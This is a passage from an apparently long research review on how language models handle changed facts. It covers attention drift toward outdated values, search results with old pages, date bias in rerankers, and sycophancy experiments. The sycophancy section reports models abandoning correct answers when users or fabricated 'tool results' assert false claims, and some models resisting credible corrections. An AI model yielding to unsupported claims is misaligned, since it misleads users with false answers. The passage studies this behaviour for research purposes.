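A more explicit question doesn't reliably help. In the conversations with the ambiguous remark, the researchers changed the question to ask for the latest explicit update and to say that later mentions of earlier choices didn't count. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 89% but lowered Qwen's from 12% to 7%. Perhaps the added words drew attention to the earlier choices, as the instruction to forget seems to have done in Wang and Sun's test.

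### What happens inside the model

A model that returns an old value might have lost the information about the current one. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which of 21 possible values was current from the model's activations just before it answered. When the model returned an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. With shuffled labels, the average was between 3% and 6%, so the probe wasn't succeeding by chance.

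The current value was therefore still available, although the probe scored about 7 points lower than it did for correct answers. A probe can only show that a classifier can extract information, and the model may not use it.

The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier text. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a *query* and compares it with a *key* from every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that position. Guo and colleagues call it *attention drift* when heads attend more to old values than to the current one.

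Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, after adjusting for length. In Llama the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in all five models with reliable controls, even when the models answered correctly. This shift is therefore a good candidate explanation for Qwen's errors, but it doesn't clearly separate right from wrong answers in Llama.

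A stronger test is to change part of the computation and see whether the answer changes. For 120 of Qwen's failures, the researchers wrote a matching prompt in which the earlier lines named other variables, so that the model answered correctly. They then copied components from the successful run into the failed one, as in activation patching, and measured how much of the difference in answer scores this recovered:

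| Component copied from the successful run | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Keys of the current value | −21.3% |

As in the earlier patching experiments, a high figure for late layers is weak evidence about the cause. The results for the keys are more informative. Making the old values match the query less well recovered about half the difference, while copying the current value's keys made the result worse. The old values seem to have received too much attention in these failures.

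The timing of the question also matters. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, replacing the current value's key with one from a successful run corrected 93% of the failures when the question came right after the update. It corrected only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. A model can apparently register an update correctly and still fail to use it later in the conversation.

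Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, found a similar pattern in eight open models with conversations about bookings and other services. Right after a user changed a detail, all the models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended about equally on both, and the other four depended more on the old one. The researchers also took cases where a model had queried a database with the outdated detail and stopped the model from attending to the old mention. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in a Llama model, while hiding other text corrected only 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused some of the errors, though probably fewer than half in the Llama model.

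### How several old values compete with the current one

A simple calculation shows why more updates make the task harder. An attention head turns its scores into shares by giving each position a weight of exp(score) and dividing by the total. Suppose that *k* old values have the same score and that the current value's score is higher by *d*. If we ignore all other text, the current value's share is

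exp(d) / (exp(d) + k).

With *d* = 1, the shares are:

| Old values (*k*) | Current value | All old values together | Each old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 8 | 25% | 75% | 9% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 1.5% |

The current value's score stays the same, but it loses most of its share as the number of old values grows. To keep a 73% share against eight old values, its score advantage would have to rise from 1 to 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1.

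The odds in favour of the current value are exp(*d*)/*k*, where *k* is the number of old values, so they halve each time *k* doubles. This fits the roughly steady loss per doubling that Wang and Sun observed. Unrelated lines take attention from old and current values alike, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. This helps explain why length alone did little harm, but not why it made errors more frequent once there were old values.

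But the formula can't be the whole explanation. With eight old values, the current one still has almost three times the share of attention of any single old value. Guo and colleagues' theory assumes that a model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of attention, but their experiments mostly used models set to always choose the most probable next token. With that setting, the theory would predict the right answer every time if the old values had equal scores. Errors can occur only if an old value scores higher than the current one, or if later layers combine the old values in a way the formula leaves out. In one important head of Pythia-160M, the strongest old value did receive about 1.3 times as much attention as the current one on failed prompts.

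An old value can score higher than the current one because of how models represent position. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match between them can rise and fall with distance instead of declining steadily. With a single rotation that repeats every ten tokens, a current value one token back can get about six times as much attention as an old value five tokens back. If both are five tokens further away, the ratio is reversed. Real models combine many rotations and can learn to keep track of order, so this example shows only that the most recent value doesn't automatically score highest.

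### Redirecting attention

If the model answers wrongly because old values attract too much attention, reducing that attention should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a number β to the current value's attention scores in selected heads and subtracting β from the old values' scores. This raises the current value's advantage over each old value by 2β. In the example with eight old values, β = 1 would increase the current value's share of attention from 25% to 72%.

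They compared this method with a reminder of the current value placed just before the question. They adjusted β to each conversation for the first five models below and kept it fixed for the last two.

| Model | Original accuracy | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
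| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

Redirecting attention preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Changing the scores at random positions had almost no effect, and favouring the old values lowered accuracy. These results are good evidence that attention can control which value a model returns, even in Llama, where the amount of attention to old values hadn't distinguished failures from correct answers.

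It is less useful as a remedy, because a program first had to find the current value by looking for the fixed phrases that announce updates in these conversations, and that program could have answered the question itself. The conversations also included the ambiguous remarks about old preferences, so the models were clearly wrong less often than the original accuracies suggest.

### Why the same models can score perfectly or fail

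The most capable models have largely solved the simplest version of the task. In another test by Guo and colleagues, each prompt gave one item 256 old identifiers before its current one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered only 4 correctly even when allowed a sentence of reasoning. But GPT-5 scored only 99 out of 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's study, where every model did worse on the latest values than on the first ones.

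The tasks differ mainly in how much a model has to track at once. Guo and colleagues asked for one current value, while Chattaraj and Raj asked for the current values of 46 variables. Each variable had up to 300 values, so the longest lists contained 13,800 interleaved pairs. Wang and Sun's results suggest that this difference alone could determine whether a model succeeds. When they kept the list the same and varied only how many categories they asked about, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% for two categories to below 5% for all 46. GPT-5 also had time to reason in the simple test, which probably helped. The weakness that Chattaraj and Raj found across all models therefore applies to long lists with many variables, and is not a reason to expect GPT-5 to forget a single change of chief executive.

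More recent models can still fail when they have to work out the current state from a log of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots in a warehouse or a software release system. Each valid operation rotated the contents of two to four slots, while cancelled operations and trial runs had no effect. Given the starting contents and the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the item in a given slot in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus 4.8's failures occurred because it reached its output limit before answering. Both models got all 40 right when they received a snapshot of the final contents instead.

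These failures are different from calling A the head of the company after reading about B, because the slot's current contents aren't written anywhere in the log. A model has to trace an item through a long chain of moves, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. In one case, Opus 4.8 traced 210 moves correctly before it made a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99.8% of the time, it will complete 250 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. All 13 of Opus 4.8's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, which is weak evidence about the cause because, with 16 items circulating for so long, most of them have probably passed through any given slot.

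A model that relies on the last mention can also be wrong. A user may mention an old plan without returning to it, or change a number on which an earlier decision depended. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 234 scenarios designed to defeat such shortcuts. In some, an earlier decision remains valid despite later changes, so always dropping the older value fails too. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-5.4-nano answered 28% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 15%. In 64% of cases, DeepSeek gave the outdated answer that the scenario was designed to elicit.

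The researchers chose difficult cases and tested inexpensive models with reasoning turned off, so these figures don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. On a subset of the scenarios, they asked models to write out the history of each relevant value before answering and gave them rules for resolving conflicts. Models scored 15 to 32 percentage points higher with this prompt than with an equally long one without that structure.

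In more ordinary conversations, strong models usually find the current value if they can see all the messages. In *Supersede* (Patel, 2026), GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of 78 questions about details that had changed during a conversation. But many assistants rely on notes instead of keeping the full text of old conversations in context. When GPT-5.4 had to answer from notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session, its accuracy fell to 77%. Often the new value was missing altogether. For example, when asked where someone called Rachel had moved, the model replied that it had no information about her. Patel works for a company that sells memory systems, but the drop is statistically clear. In a test with 25 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48. Allowing it 24 times as much space for notes did not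 improve the result.

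## Testing how a model handles old and new documents from a search

Unlike statements in a conversation, which are usually in chronological order, search results are sorted largely by how well they match the question, so this week's article about B may appear above or below older articles about A. The model has to work out which page describes the present. It can use the date on a page, the page's position in the results, or the time of the events the page describes, and these can lead to different answers.

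### Date, position and event time

Suppose that Z ran a company until 2016, A ran it for the next ten years, and B took over on 1 May 2026. In December 2026 a user asks who runs it, and a search returns three pages in this order:

| Position | Date on the page | Content | Time described | Head named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 November 2026 | Reprint of an old interview | 2014 | Z |
| 2 | 4 May 2026 | Press release about the new head | May 2026 | B |
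| 3 | 20 January 2026 | Article about the company's results | January 2026 | A |

The newest page contains the oldest information. A model that relies on the newest date will answer Z, one that relies on the last page will answer A, and one that compares the times the pages describe will answer B.

This arrangement can't distinguish a model that trusts the newest date from one that trusts the first page, because the reprint has the newest date and comes first. Showing the pages in all six possible orders separates the two. A model that follows dates will answer Z every time, while a model that follows the first or last position will happen to give the right answer, B, in two of the six orders.

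It can be hard to find out when the events in a document happened. If the reprint didn't mention 2014, the model would have a page from November that calls Z the head. It could still reason that a company seldom replaces a new head within about six months (a chance of about 7% if heads stay for seven years on average), and that former heads rarely return.

A page can also describe a change before it happens. If the company had announced in April that B would start in May, the newest page in April would have named B while A was still in charge.

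### Building the test

The basic method is to find a page that changed, keep both versions, and ask a question whose answer differs between them. Researchers then vary how many old versions the model sees, their order, and whether their dates are visible. They also need a control that replaces the outdated passage with a similar one that contains no answer, because any extra text might distract a model.

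Small details can spoil the test. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) excludes old documents that carry a label such as "archived", so that the date is the only sign of a document's age. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) keeps the misleading passage out of the search query so that it can't influence which documents the search returns.

Current, outdated and hedged answers need separate scores. "Unsure" is less harmful than an outdated name but less useful than "A until April, B since May", which is the best answer. A program that checks only for the outdated name would mark that answer wrong because it contains both names.

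### HoH: two versions of the same article

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the largest test of this kind, *HOH*, from monthly copies of Wikipedia between June and November 2024. They used a diff algorithm, which programmers use to compare versions of code, to find 3.7 million pairs of changed sentences. Simple rules removed spelling corrections, changed pronouns and common rewordings. A small language model then read each remaining pair, with deleted words struck through and added words underlined, and judged whether a fact had changed. It was right about 97% of the time on pairs that people had labelled. Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions with an old and a new answer for the 134,000 pairs that were left, and further checks reduced these to 96,124 questions.

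The method cannot distinguish corrected mistakes from changes in the facts themselves, but this matters little here because the newer version is normally better in both cases.

Ouyang and colleagues tested models on 10,000 of the questions, but GPT-4o answered only 1,000 of them. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date of each document, and asked for an up-to-date answer or "Unsure". The table shows the share of correct answers when a model saw two passages.

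| Model | Current passage and a similar one without the answer | Current and outdated, newest first | Current and outdated, newest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.6% | 74.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8% | 42.1% | 70.0% |

A single outdated passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points, averaged over the two orders, even though the correct answer was still there. Unrelated text lowered it far less. With six similar passages instead of one, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell by less than a point.

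The order of the passages greatly affected how well the models did, though it shouldn't affect a model that reads the dates. The Llama models did better when the current passage came first, while Qwen and GPT-4o did better when it came last, so no fixed order would suit all four.

Ouyang and colleagues also calculated an overall score by subtracting the share of harmful answers from the share of correct ones. Qwen's score fell to −2.77 when they added five similar passages and put the newest first. Harmful answers therefore slightly outnumbered correct ones, but that doesn't support their description of the result as worse than random guessing. "Harmful" covers every wrong answer that doesn't express uncertainty, so the score doesn't separate outdated names from invented ones.

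With an outdated passage and no current one, Llama 3.1 70B gave a harmful answer 83% of the time. Without any documents, it did so 29% of the time and mostly declined to answer. Ouyang and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is only partly fair because a page from a few months ago is usually good evidence of who runs a company now, and HoH contains only questions whose answers had changed. The ideal response would have given the date of the information, but the prompt asked for as few words as possible. These errors are due more to the search than to the model. *TEMPO* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem. Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 on time-related questions without documents, lower with every search method tested, and 80.5 with ideal documents.

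Better searching would help, but it is difficult to remove old pages without losing current ones. In HoH's own search engine, the top five results included the current version for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. A penalty for older pages reduced the share of questions with an outdated version to 50%, but it also reduced the share with the current version to 70%.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness of HoH. Nearly all of its outdated documents have earlier dates than the correct ones, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest document. This makes the 2025 results look worse, because the models failed even though a very simple rule would have worked. A high score on HoH also wouldn't show that a model could handle the reprinted interview with Z.

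### Whether models prefer pages that look new

Many search systems use a model called a reranker to reorder the results before another model answers from them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models favour passages with newer dates when used as rerankers. For each of 129 search questions, a model first ranked 100 passages. The researchers then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, without otherwise changing the text, and had the model rank the passages again.

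For every model, the mean year of the top ten passages became more recent. The shift ranged from 0.82 years for Qwen2.5-72B to 4.78 years for Llama 3 8B, and individual passages moved by up to 95 places. In a second experiment, four of the models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. The researchers then dated the passage a model had preferred 1980 and the other one 2025. Llama 3 8B reversed its choice in 25% of cases on average, and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

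These shifts are smaller than they sound, and dates may not have caused all of them. Each place in the first ranking corresponded to one year, so a shift of 4.78 years means the new top ten came, on average, from about five places further down. A complete reversal of the list would have produced a shift of 90 years. The top ten also started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer. The second experiment counted every reversal as a preference for the newer date, though adding almost any words can change a close choice. Giving the newer date to the passage the model already preferred would have shown how many reversals happen anyway.

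Hu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that dates influence models. When they swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

Whether this influence is a fault depends on whether the fact can change. If a page from 1980 and one from 2025 name different heads of a company, the model should go with the newer page. If they give different birthplaces for the same person, the dates are no reason to prefer either, and the older page may even be closer to the original records. A preference for new dates is also easy to exploit, because a website can change the date on a page without changing anything else.

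An, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *FRESCO*, concluding that rerankers prefer old passages that closely match the question. They gave 19 rerankers questions about facts that had changed, each with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones from Wikipedia, all marked with their dates. Between 84% and 98% of the passages that the rerankers placed above the correct one were outdated. The conclusion may well be true, but the percentage also depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated.

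Their comparison of wordings is more informative. Some questions asked for "the most recent person" to coach a team and others asked who "is handling" the job, but the correct answer to both is the current coach. The best reranker's average precision (which is 100 if the correct passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second) was 66 for the first wording and 59 for the second. A model that responds to dates can therefore still fail to use them when the question doesn't mention recency.

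A general bonus for newer pages doesn't solve this. In An and colleagues' tests, TempRALM, a method that adds such a bonus, raised average precision on changing facts from 62 to 78, but it lowered the score from 61 to 40 on ordinary questions, where the researchers had assigned the dates at random.

### When the text and the question refer to different times

The newest information can also be wrong for a question about the past. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, asked questions such as who was president of the United States on 11 July 2007, and added a paragraph about Donald Trump's election in 2024. The paragraph is true but irrelevant, and the model has to answer "George W. Bush" from memory. In a second version, the question was about the end of 2024 and the paragraph described an earlier officeholder or team. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models and examined five of them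 more closely. Their shares of correct answers were:

| Model | Past date, no text | Past date, newer text | End of 2024, no text | End of 2024, older text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 57.3% | 70.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.5% | 26.6% | 54.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 10.8% | 53.1% | 42.1% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% | 10.0% | 51.0% | 42.7% |

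In tests by Zhu and colleagues, models' scores fell by an average of 47.66% with newer text and 18.17% with older text, relative to each model's score without any text. These drops amount to 25 and 10.5 percentage points. The models were better at noticing that a text was too old than that it was too new. A tendency to prefer newer information would produce this pattern, but the study didn't test that explanation.

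Dates in the text helped some models more than others. With the dates included, GPT-4o gave the paragraph's answer to 15% of the questions about the past, while Phi-4 gave it to 78%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the dates, GPT-4o's figure rose to 40%.

These questions still involve only one text and the model's memory. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) gave models texts that contain several answers from different years. Their first dataset, Temporal Wiki, is based on the TempLAMA questions of Dhingra and colleagues. In one example, the model is asked which team LeBron James played for in 2014 and is given different versions of his Wikipedia page, without the tables and lists that would make the answer easy to find.

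They compared three ways of supplying the information. The model could read a whole page, or only the passages that best matched the question. In the third method, a model first turned the text into short records, each with a subject, a relation, a value and a time, such as "company, head, B, May 2026". It then answered from the records that matched the question. Özer and Yıldız report separate results for questions that a model could and couldn't answer from memory, and combining these gives the overall accuracy:

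| Model | Memory only | Whole latest page | Passages from the latest page | Dated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 71% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 68% | 71% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 66% | 73% | 85% |

The whole page helped on balance, but it also made Llama 3.1 70B miss 24% of the questions it could answer from memory. The dated records brought the two small models close to the large one, which gained little more from the records than from well-chosen passages.

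The second dataset, Unified Clark, joins all the dated news articles about a person or organisation into one long document. Its questions require every answer over time, such as all the teams someone has played for. GPT-4o mini scored 47% with the full document, 48% with selected passages and 69% with dated records. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 43%, 68% and 76%.

Dated records probably help because they make the event time explicit and remove the influence of position. But the model still has to extract the right time. If it recorded the reprinted interview as "company, head, Z, November 2026", the answer would be wrong again, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

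### How current search assistants perform

Recent models handle documents that are merely outdated much better. Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions about recent facts, many chosen because earlier models had failed on them, and tested models with fixed sets of documents. The sets were similar in length, and each included the correct documents.

| Other documents in the context | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
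|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a related question, often newer | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus republished old claims and invented ones | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone lowered both models' scores by about 6 points. Moving the correct document to another position did not significantly affect GPT-5.4-mini, although it did affect the models that Ouyang and colleagues had tested. Cases are harder when the newest page is the wrong one. For example, one question is who holds a record for music awards. A 2026 page about which *artist* has won the most looks like an update, but it answers a different question.

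Republished claims are old statements with a new date. Z. Hu and colleagues always added them together with invented claims, so the table can't show how much harm each did. The pages also had web addresses that were unusually easy to distrust, such as "totally-real-news.info", while real republished articles often appear on respectable sites.

With live search, GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the 144 questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. Hu and colleagues found that when the models failed, they had often retrieved the necessary information but relied on a page that contradicted it. The researchers also checked the test's reference answers for errors, and 76% of the errors they found were answers that had gone out of date.

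On simpler questions, the main risk is that an assistant doesn't read the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026. When the model answered a plain question, it was right 93.5% of the time. But in 54% of its searches, it opened no page and relied on the short excerpts in the list of results.

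In one case, a model had to check whether Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on the site. Searching for Chriss's name probably skewed the results toward old pages, because pages that mention him are more likely to be old.

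Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open models identical search results. Answers based only on excerpts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps, because models may open pages more often for certain kinds of question. A further experiment supports the idea that it does. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the same page was placed directly in its context.

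A model can cite a source and still give an outdated answer. In 27 of 33 such cases, the cited page contradicted the answer, so a user who followed the link would often have found the right name.

Even an assistant that opens the right page may see an old version of it. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages online, changed them and asked several search services about them. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored copies, including copies fetched for other users, and largely ignored the website's instructions on how long a copy stays valid. After a change, their answers could reflect the old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more. This delay hardly matters for most facts, but on the day B takes over, a model could read the company's official page correctly and still answer A, and its answer wouldn't show how old the copy was.

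## Testing whether a model responds to evidence or to the user's disagreement

Many models change their answer when a user writes "No, it's C", even though that message has no publisher or date, whereas a web page usually has a publisher and often a date. Researchers have two main explanations for why models change their answers.

The older explanation is that human ratings trained the model to give answers the user will approve of. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that models that correctly rejected false sums tended to endorse them once the user claimed to agree with them. This fits the explanation well, because a user's opinion is hardly evidence about addition.

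Shapira and colleagues argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user. In their view, models revise their answers based on whatever is in the context, which is usually helpful, and factual sycophancy occurs when a model gives a claim made without evidence more weight than it deserves.

Both explanations predict that the model will accept C, but their predictions differ if someone other than the user names C, or if the user will never see the answer. In either case, a model that seeks approval should have much less reason to accept C. A model that overrates assertions should still accept C from a stranger, and more readily from an expert.

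### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They took multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro and kept those that a model answered correctly. They then added one sentence in favour of a wrong option, always the most plausible one according to another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The sentence came either with the question or, once the model had answered, after the words "Are you sure?"

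The claim stayed the same, but its source varied. In some versions, the user wrote "I believe the answer is C" or reported that a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources had given that answer. In another, the model called a lookup tool, which returned C.

Every kind of source led models to abandon correct answers, but apparently credible sources changed answers far more often than the user's own belief did. When the researchers described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often as the figure rose. Tool results were particularly influential, and most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user merely reported a tool's result as when the models had called the tool themselves. A user can therefore make an unsupported claim much more persuasive by falsely saying that it came from a tool.

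The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options, and repeated each prompt with the two options swapped. When models changed their answers, they switched to the professor's option more often than the user's, often by a large margin. If sycophancy toward the user were the main cause, they would have switched to the user's option more often.

In the most direct test of the approval account, the researchers' prompt told the models either that the user would read the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. To check that the models hadn't ignored this information, the researchers added a small side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response. The side task showed that the models could use the information when it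 affected their score.

This result is evidence against deliberate flattery, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing, because if training has made agreement automatic, a model will agree whether or not anyone is watching. Both prompts also told the model that only factual correctness affected its score, which may have weakened any incentive to please the user.

### Less sycophantic or harder to correct

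A low rate of agreement with users can come from good judgment or from a general reluctance to change. To tell these apart, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and had the user or a trustworthy source endorse the correct answer. These made up half of the set. Over the whole set, the two Claude models adopted the suggested answer at these rates:

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a credible source | Difference |
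|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also seldom accepted a credible correction. The averages combine correct and false suggestions, so they only set limits on the rate for each. If both kinds count equally, Sonnet 5 followed the credible source at least 96% of the time for each kind, while Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the source's correct suggestions. On the same assumption, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56% of the user's false suggestions, and Opus 5 accepted at most 42%.

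Neither model does well. Sonnet 5 gives far too much weight to a bare "I believe", while Opus 5 gives a textbook almost the same weight as a user's guess. Opus 5 would rank well ahead of Sonnet 5 on avoiding sycophancy alone, but behind it on how much each model distinguishes between good and poor support. The second ranking may matter more for a user with a genuine press release about B.

The same link appeared within single models. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user reduced both that deference and the models' willingness to follow credible sources, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models. Tests of any remedy for sycophancy therefore have to check whether it also makes a model harder to correct.

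### Removing the weights that support sycophancy

If sycophancy is a form of in-context updating, disabling the parts of a network that support it should also weaken useful updating. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two small open models. They collected 512 examples per model in which it had yielded to a user's wrong suggestion or doubt, and estimated how much each weight contributed. If ℓ is the negative log-probability of the sycophantic answer, setting a weight *w* to zero changes ℓ by approximately

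−w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the remaining weights, they set the 1,000 with the highest scores to zero, out of several billion in the model. They used no examples of credible sources to select the weights.

The table gives results before and after this pruning. "Movement" is the increase in the log-odds of the suggested answer.

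| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to a user's wrong suggestion or doubt | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Yields to pushback after answering | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| Movement towards a user's wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Movement towards a reliable source's right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 57.0% → 57.7% | 67.9% → 64.3% |

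Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on sycophancy, so the choice of weights matters. But zeroing the chosen weights also reduced useful updating. In Llama, movement towards a reliable source's correct answer fell by 53%, while movement towards the user's wrong answer fell by 35%. In Qwen, the first fell by 25% and the second by 42%, so the intervention was at least somewhat selective there.

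The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples of updating from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. That is far more overlap than chance would produce among billions of weights, but less than the 70% to 85% found when the original selection was repeated with new examples. The two behaviours therefore use some of the same weights, but others may be specific to how the model responds to users.

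### What the approval account still explains

Some of Shapira and colleagues' results fit the approval account better. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party such as a friend, although neither had any credentials. However, in the prompts about friends, the user only passed on the claim without endorsing it, which makes it slightly weaker evidence.

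When a model yields to a user's wishes, it is harder to explain this as a response to evidence. The researchers also gave the two small models messages such as "I really want the answer to be C" and "I'd be pleased if you said C", which contain no information about the correct answer. Llama yielded to these 57.7% of the time, about as often as to statements of belief and doubt. Qwen yielded 73.6% of the time, much more often than to such statements. An instruction to reflect before agreeing reduced Llama's rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for beliefs and doubts, and it also helped Qwen much more with wishes. This suggests that the models handle the two somewhat differently. But a message like "Please let it be C" is close to an instruction, so a model may be obeying the user rather than trying to please them. The researchers did not run this test on the frontier models.

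*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer raised their error rates by 7.60 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 10.98 points when the user stated a belief. The extra 3.38 points would be expected if warmer models are also more eager to agree, but most of the increase occurred without any stated belief. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, especially statements in the first person. A user who commits to an answer provides more evidence for it and may also seem to care more about agreement, so either could explain the difference.

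Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models from three families a claim from a user and a claim from a document at the same time. Most of the models relied more on the document, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant (post-training) strengthened this preference. This suggests that post-training doesn't mainly teach models to please users, since that would be expected to increase the user's share of influence. However, most models could not effectively separate helpful claims from harmful ones, so their reliance on documents doesn't mean they judge them well.

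### Yielding when certain and when uncertain

A model that is unsure who runs the company should be easier to persuade than one that is sure, even under the Bayesian standard. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, therefore measured each model's uncertainty before applying any pressure. They asked six open models the same question 100 times each, and GPT-5.4 50 times, with some randomness in the output. From the share *p* of answers that went to each option, they calculated the entropy,

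H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is 0 if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it spreads its answers evenly over four. They then suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. The models switched at these rates:

| Questions | Average, certain (H = 0) | Average, uncertain (H > 0) | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
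| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty changed the switching rate for most models. In an extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B's rate on economics questions rose from 7.0% under certainty to 77.2% under uncertainty. The researchers call the switches under certainty "pure sycophancy" and say that earlier measurements overstated it by counting every switch. They did, but only slightly. Across all questions, the average rates were 2.1 to 3.0 points higher than the rates under certainty, so visible uncertainty doesn't account for most of the switches in this test.

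Some of the answers labeled "certain" were also less than certain, because a model that picks an option 99% of the time has a 37% chance of picking it in all 100 trials. And a model that switches from a certain answer may be giving the user's suggestion too much weight as evidence rather than being sycophantic. Both kinds of switching became more common when the suggested option was more plausible or the user seemed more expert, as the updating account would predict.

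### Where in training the behaviour appears

If human ratings cause sycophancy, models never trained on them should not show it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families. These included base models, versions fine-tuned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), versions further trained on comparisons between answers (preference optimisation), and the final releases. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

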